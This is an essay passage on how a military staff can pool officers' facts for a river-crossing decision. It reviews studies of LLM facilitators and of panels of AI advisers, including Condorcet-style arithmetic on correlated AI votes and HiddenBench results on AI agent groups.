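The assistant should fill in the last column only after the rest of the table is complete, because officers tend to trust a fact more if several of them already knew it. The column shows the chief which rows need an extra hearing. The chief reads those six rows aloud, asks the officer who supplied each one to explain it, and comes back to them later in the discussion. To stop the officers from testing only the facts they dislike, the chief asks the same questions about every row: who saw this, when, and what happens if it's wrong. This will raise awkward questions about the bridge's rows too, such as whether the neighbouring brigade will really be free to help.

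A ranking needs more than two options, and the truck problem suggests a third, waiting two days and then using the bridge. Each officer now privately ranks all three options on a slip and gives it to the chief, who doesn't announce the results. Unanimous rankings mean something different at this stage because everyone has seen all 11 facts, but they may still reflect the preference the officers arrived with. If all three officers rank the bridge first, the chief should make the staff go back through the seven rows for the ford before moving on.

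Meanwhile, someone has given the AI the table and the order and kept its answer hidden. If it weighs the facts equally, it recommends the ford over the bridge. The chief asks it for its recommendation and the rows that the recommendation depends on. Each officer then names something that the AI did not have. The intelligence officer may have had to leave out a secret report, or the logistics officer may know that the depot's fuel belongs to another brigade until Friday. If a missing fact matters and the rules allow it, the staff adds it to the table and the AI answers again.

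A table this small hardly needs an AI. An AI would be more useful for a real plan with a few hundred rows, where it could find rows that contradict each other or compare the table with the order. It would also give the staff a second ranking to debate. The danger is that its answers would sound more certain than the facts justify, so the officers should treat its count as one way to add up the table and look hardest at the rows where their weights differ from the AI's.

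The staff then agrees on a ranking. Each officer writes down the best remaining objection to the top option, signs it, and lists the evidence that would settle it. If the staff recommends the ford, the intelligence officer might write that the enemy tank company could return before the brigade arrives, and that a drone flight the evening before would show whether it had. The commander gets the ranking, the three private rankings made before the AI answered, the objections, and a line on what the AI had read.

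| Step | Minutes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers write facts from their own fields | 5 | Tested on students: safe if a common display follows, harmful on paper alone |
| One table, with each fact listed once | 10 | Tested on students, with facts that needed no weighing |
| The chief repeats unique facts and questions every row | 15 | Leaders' repetition observed in medical teams; the equal questioning is inferred |
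| Private ranking before the AI's answer | 5 | Judging before the AI tested on recorded judgments, with no hidden profile; doing it after pooling is inferred |
| The AI answers from the table and officers name what it lacked | 10 | Inferred |
| The staff ranks all the options together | 10 | Tested face to face, with mixed results |
| Written objections go to the commander | 5 | Inferred |

The times allotted are guesses and add up to an hour. The brigade from the 101st Airborne took about 23 hours to produce each order, so one session would use roughly 4% of that time. The burden is greater than that percentage suggests, because the session needs all the section officers at once, and observers at the training centres found that logistics and medical officers often can't attend. An officer who can't come should at least send the list of facts and join by telephone, since the telephone groups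 did well.

If the staff has only fifteen minutes, the first two steps are the ones to keep. Getting an AI recommendation without the table would save more time, but at this river the AI would recommend the bridge.

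## Using the AI as facilitator, or asking several AIs

In the session at the river, the chief of staff ran the discussion and the AI answered once, near the end. A staff could instead have a language model run the discussion without proposing an answer. An LLM facilitator summarises what people have said, prompts quiet members and challenges early agreement, while the members supply the facts and make the choice. Alternatively, the staff could ask several AIs for recommendations, so that no single answer becomes everybody's starting point. Researchers have tried both approaches since 2024, with mixed results.

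### Arguing with the AI's answer

The earliest of these experiments followed up the finding that groups agreed with a risk-scoring program more often than individuals did. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a program that was right on about 56% of the cases. In most groups, a GPT-3.5 chatbot also played devil's advocate, challenging either the program's prediction or the one most members had first made privately. One version only posted three short questions at the start. The other read every message and, when it judged that the writer was arguing for the prediction it was challenging, replied with a sentence or two against it.

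Of the four combinations, only the chatbot that argued against the program's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no chatbot. The evidence is thin (p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, luck could explain the result. This chatbot also didn't significantly reduce how often groups accepted a wrong prediction, which is what a staff would mainly want it to do. Its groups wrote considerably more than the control groups. They made the best decisions but rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control groups did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5), so a staff using this chatbot would probably complain about its meetings.

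Arguing with the majority made no measurable difference. Chiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was not persuasive enough, or that members who felt challenged no longer wanted to talk. This is a reason, though a weak one, for a staff to aim the objections at the AI's recommendation, which nobody at the table has to defend. If software raises the objections, a junior officer at least doesn't have to contradict a colonel for the sake of argument.

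### A facilitator without the facts

Two of the same researchers also worked on *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, in which the devil's advocate was one of three tools. The 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, using ten ratings of each candidate. Everyone saw four of the ten ratings, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, four against three for each rival, and participants had to pass a short test on this rule before starting. Each member's information stayed on the screen during the discussion. Each member's own sheet favoured a different candidate, so one member in every group had a sheet that favoured the best one.

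The facilitator, GPT-5, could post a summary, nudge a member who had said little, or make the case for a rival candidate when the group seemed to agree. A program decided when it should speak:

1. Every ten seconds, the program checked the chat for a new message.
2. If there was one, GPT-5 read the conversation and scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100, according to how much it would help at that moment.
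3. The program compared the highest score with a threshold of 70. If the score was 70 or lower, the facilitator stayed silent.
4. If the score was higher, a second request to GPT-5 produced a message of that type in fewer than 75 words.
5. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the program discarded the message and started again. Otherwise it sent the message.

The scoring instructions described 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so the facilitator spoke only when GPT-5 rated the need as more than moderate. The score for a summary went up when members were discussing several ratings at once or asking what they had covered. The score for a nudge went up when somebody had not spoken in the last eight or ten messages or had offered only general remarks, and the score for a devil's advocate went up when everybody agreed quickly and nobody objected. Each score went down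 if the facilitator had recently done the same thing. The researchers chose the threshold of 70 after reading pilot conversations and did not test others.

GPT-5 had no access to the ratings, but its instructions listed which member held which topics, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's research funding. The list resembles the announced expert roles that helped student groups. A headquarters could write one from its organisation chart, though the chart would not show who has the latest reports.

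Some groups had one facilitator that posted to everyone. In others, each member had a private facilitator whose messages only that member saw. Both versions raised the share of correct groups, meaning those in which all three members voted for the best candidate, from 32.6% to 56.5%. Facilitated groups also voted unanimously for any candidate more often. The study reports this separately as odds ratios, and with 46 groups in each condition, only one set of counts fits them.

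| Groups that voted | No facilitator | Private facilitators | One shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimously for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimously for a worse candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimously | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Half of the groups without a facilitator ended with a split vote, compared with 17 of the 92 groups that had one. Unanimous groups were only slightly more likely to be right with a facilitator (69%, or 52 of 75) than without one (65%, or 15 of 23). Most of the improvement came from groups that would otherwise have stayed divided. With a facilitator they agreed, usually on the right candidate but sometimes on a wrong one. The paper doesn't report how many of the divided groups had a two-to-one majority for the best candidate. If many did, and if the majority decided, as it might on a staff, the facilitator's advantage would shrink.

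The chat shows the same move towards agreement. Members of facilitated groups sent 57% to 59% more messages agreeing with a choice, after allowing for how much each group talked. This happened even though the tool's third function is to stir up disagreement, and 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% with the shared one received at least one devil's-advocate message. The researchers sorted messages into five types, but none was an objection, so the study can't show whether people raised fewer doubts or settled more of them. The pay also encouraged agreement, because members earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate.

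The researchers counted the members in each group who could see that the best candidate was ahead, given their own sheet and everything said in the chat. This gives some evidence on whether the agreement had good grounds. In 28 of the groups without a facilitator, at most one member could see this, and six of those groups (21%) still agreed on the best candidate. With a facilitator, 25 of 56 such groups did (45%). The facilitators may have made members more willing to listen to the one person who knew. That can't explain all 25 agreements, because in 11 of the 56 groups nobody could see that the best candidate was ahead, and six of those 11 agreed on him anyway.

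A split vote among the staff is useful information for a commander. If a facilitator turns most split votes into unanimous ones without making unanimity more reliable, the commander loses a warning that the staff disagreed. The staff would keep that warning if it collected private rankings before the facilitator's first summary and sent written objections up with the recommendation, though nobody in this experiment tried this.

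The shared facilitator has some advantages over private ones. Groups using it brought up an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's six privately held ratings, compared with 1.7 for groups without a facilitator, and participants rated it higher on seven of eight questions. Some people with private facilitators disliked that everyone was getting different messages.

### More facts, no better decisions

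*Bringing Everyone to the Table* tested a simpler facilitator on a harder problem. Its 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sports event, with 30 facts about the cities spread among each group's members. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a volunteer from the same pool of participants as facilitator, a single reminder to share what they knew, or no help.

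The groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than the groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. This is probably because GPT-4o called on people by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants found this useful and others felt singled out.

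The extra facts didn't lead to better choices. The researchers used the facts each group had mentioned to work out which city it should have chosen, adding one point for each advantage and subtracting one for each drawback.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

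None of the differences between the four conditions is statistically significant. The gap between the two rows is much larger and means that many groups had enough facts in front of them to choose correctly but still chose another city. As research on early preferences would predict, the choices were also more closely related to the facts about the city members had favoured from the start than to the facts about the best city. A point for the early favourite was associated with almost twice as large a change in the odds as a point for the best city.

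The two experiments differ in many ways, so it isn't certain why one facilitator improved decisions and the other did not. The most important difference is probably what members believed at the start. Every member of the city groups had a sheet that favoured the same wrong city, while each professorship group had three different favourites, one of them right. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups also did far better when their members disagreed at the start and one of them was right. Members of the professorship groups also knew they only had to count the "exceptional" ratings, so a good summary almost gave them the answer. The city groups had to decide for themselves how much a friendly population matters compared with humid weather.

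The facilitators also had different roles. GPT-5 intervened when it rated the need as high, and it could argue for a rival candidate. GPT-4o intervened at set times, with messages averaging 79 words, and only collected information. GPT-5 is also the stronger model. In addition, the city experiment counted a majority choice, so it could not detect a gain that came only from getting the last member to agree.

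The river crossing is more like the city problem. All three officers arrive preferring the bridge, and they have no rule for weighing a fuel depot against a rehearsal. A facilitator like the one in the professorship study would notice three people agreeing quickly and would probably argue for the ford, but the only point it could find for the ford in the order is the shorter route. A nudge would be more useful. With a list of who covers what, the facilitator could ask the logistics officer about the roads to both crossings and the fires officer what the guns can reach. The trucks and the radar might then come up, though the city groups give little reason to expect that the officers would change their minds.

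The professorship study suggests that an AI facilitator that isn't given the facts could suit groups that don't want to share sensitive information with an AI. But the study's facilitator read the whole conversation, and the members typed their ratings into it. In a headquarters, such a system would need clearance for everything the officers say.

### How a neutral facilitator moves the result

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments on whether facilitators influence a decision that has no right answer. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. Each group had three rounds, each with three different charities and five minutes of typed discussion. Members proposed a split before and after talking, and the researchers measured how closely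 the three proposals agreed. The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second compared having no facilitator with two versions of a Gemini facilitator, one that mostly summarised and one that followed a list of common discussion problems and asked questions.

None of the facilitators significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. Facilitation did change how groups divided the money. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, those with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less, and those with the summarising one gave it 3.8 points less. The researchers looked for these shifts only after seeing the data, but both are too large to be easily explained by chance.

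The transcripts suggest how this happened. The facilitators kept restating the splits that members had proposed, including extreme ones, and the repeated figures became reference points for the group. The facilitators had no stake in any charity and did not recommend a split, but a summary can influence a group somewhat as a recommendation does, because everyone reads one member's remark a second time. The facilitators also wrote most of the text. The summarising version wrote about 59% of the words in its groups' chats, and in the first study GPT-5 mini wrote about 85%.

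Participants still liked the facilitators. Many said that the summaries and questions ensured everyone was heard, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and people sent slightly fewer messages (14 per round instead of 15). Parisi and colleagues also found that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators shifted the result. A headquarters therefore could not rely on its officers to tell it whether a facilitator was steering them. It could run the same planning problem with and without the facilitator and compare the plans, although it would need many staffs to detect a shift of five points.

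### When more AIs give a better answer

The case for asking several AIs rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each of several advisers answers a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time, and that one adviser's mistakes don't make another's more likely. The majority is then right more often than one adviser alone, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of advisers grows. With three advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

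0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 94.2% of the time, and among nine, 98.0%. If each adviser is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right.

The independence condition fails in practice, because AI models learn from similar data and those in a headquarters may also read the same files. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an audit in which nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. Two independent votes are no better than one, because the second either agrees with the first or produces a tie. If each adviser is right 80% of the time and a coin toss breaks ties, the pair is also right 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 80% of the time.

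As a simple model of the cases between these extremes, suppose that on half of all questions the AIs all give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half they answer independently.

| Number of AIs, each right 80% of the time | Majority right, if independent | Unanimous answer right, if independent | Majority right, if they share an answer half the time | Unanimous answer right, if they share an answer half the time |
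|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 98.5% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | above 99.9% | 89.0% | 82.4% |

In this model, the majority's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many AIs the staff consults. The last column shows that unanimity becomes less reassuring as the panel grows. Nine independent advisers will rarely all agree, so when nine AIs do, the most likely reason is that they share a source, in which case their agreement counts as only one opinion.

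Sasahara and colleagues found something similar in simulations with another form of correlation. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a moderate correlation they were all wrong about once in 2,000, and with a stronger one about once in 66. The staff could not tell from a unanimous vote alone whether the advisers were independent or correlated.

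Their main subject is the opposite case, a panel that disagrees. Adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes it more likely that at least two advisers will be on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but the panel splits this way 61% of the time. If p is each adviser's accuracy, q = 1 − p, and K is the number of advisers, the chance of at most one dissenter shrinks roughly like pᴷ as K grows, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ. These rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), which gives p = 4q, or 80%. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel splits more often than its majority is right. This first happens with 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and with six if each is right 60% of the time.

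A split is therefore no sign that something has gone wrong, but its size matters. If independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q) raised to the power of its lead in votes. When five AIs that are each right 80% of the time divide four to one, the lead is three and the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1. When they divide three to two, the lead is one and the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single AI, so an officer is right to give that split no more weight than one AI's answer.

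### What people do with a panel of AIs

Tests on people suggest that small panels of AIs help a little. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan answer 50 questions each, about whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see the other person again. Participants answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were small prediction programs that were each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into sentences.

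Participants gave better final answers with three AIs than with one on two of the three kinds of question. On income, for instance, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Participants with five AIs did not do significantly better than those with one on any kind of question. In theory, the majority of three independent AIs of this quality would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. Participants got little of that benefit, partly because they sometimes kept their own answers and presumably also because the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases and shared some mistakes.

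How much the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The next table shows how often people who saw five AIs switched from their own answer to the majority's.

| How the five AIs divided | Income | Reoffending | Speed dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI made participants significantly less likely to switch answers on the questions about reoffending and dating. Dissent also helped participants keep correct answers. When three AIs were unanimous and wrong, participants who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When two AIs were wrong and the third disagreed with them, those figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%. But people were also less likely to follow a correct majority when one AI dissented. With a three-to-two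 split, they became less confident on two kinds of question, and seeing the AIs' advice did not significantly improve their accuracy on any kind.

This suggests showing a staff any dissenting AI answer alongside the recommendation, since a summary of only the majority view would leave out what helps officers hold on to a correct objection. However, the evidence comes from people working alone. In a meeting, an officer who already agreed with the dissenting AI might quote it in support, as members of the risk-score groups quoted their program, and the dissent could strengthen the position of whoever spoke first.

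The source of the dissent also matters. Denzel's planners at US Forces Japan learned from several AI framings by studying how each one failed, without counting votes. Giving each officer a different AI would be a form of the personalised advice that Fügener and colleagues favoured, but it would make officers' errors less alike only if the AIs made different errors.

### Teams of AIs with divided facts

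None of this helps at the river if every AI reads only the shared file, because models from three different companies would then all recommend the bridge. Each would still recommend it if the staff tried to make them independent by also giving each one a different section's running estimate. That would recreate the hidden profile among the AIs, with the same result as when the three officers consulted an AI privately.

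Letting the AIs talk to one another before they vote does not reliably solve this. HiddenBench, a collection of hidden-profile problems that Li, Naito and Shirado first published in May 2025 and later enlarged, tests groups of AI agents as psychologists test groups of people. Each agent starts with some of the facts, then the group discusses the problem and chooses. Across 15 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. So the models could solve most of the problems when they had all the facts, and the groups failed because the agents did not pool their facts in discussion. The best models are now much stronger, and the gap may have narrowed.

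The result applies to plans for AI staffs. In the prototype that Noll and McConnell describe, copies of one model play the chief of staff and every section under him. If each copy read only its own section's reports and sent the chief of staff a recommendation, the system could repeat the three officers' mistake within seconds.

The remedy is easier to apply with software than with people. A chief of staff can't give one officer everything that fourteen others know, but the staff can easily load all the running estimates into one AI. In the river example, that AI would then recommend the ford. Where classification rules keep the files apart, each agent could pass on a list of every fact it is allowed to release, with sources and without a recommendation, as the chief of staff first asked the officers to do.
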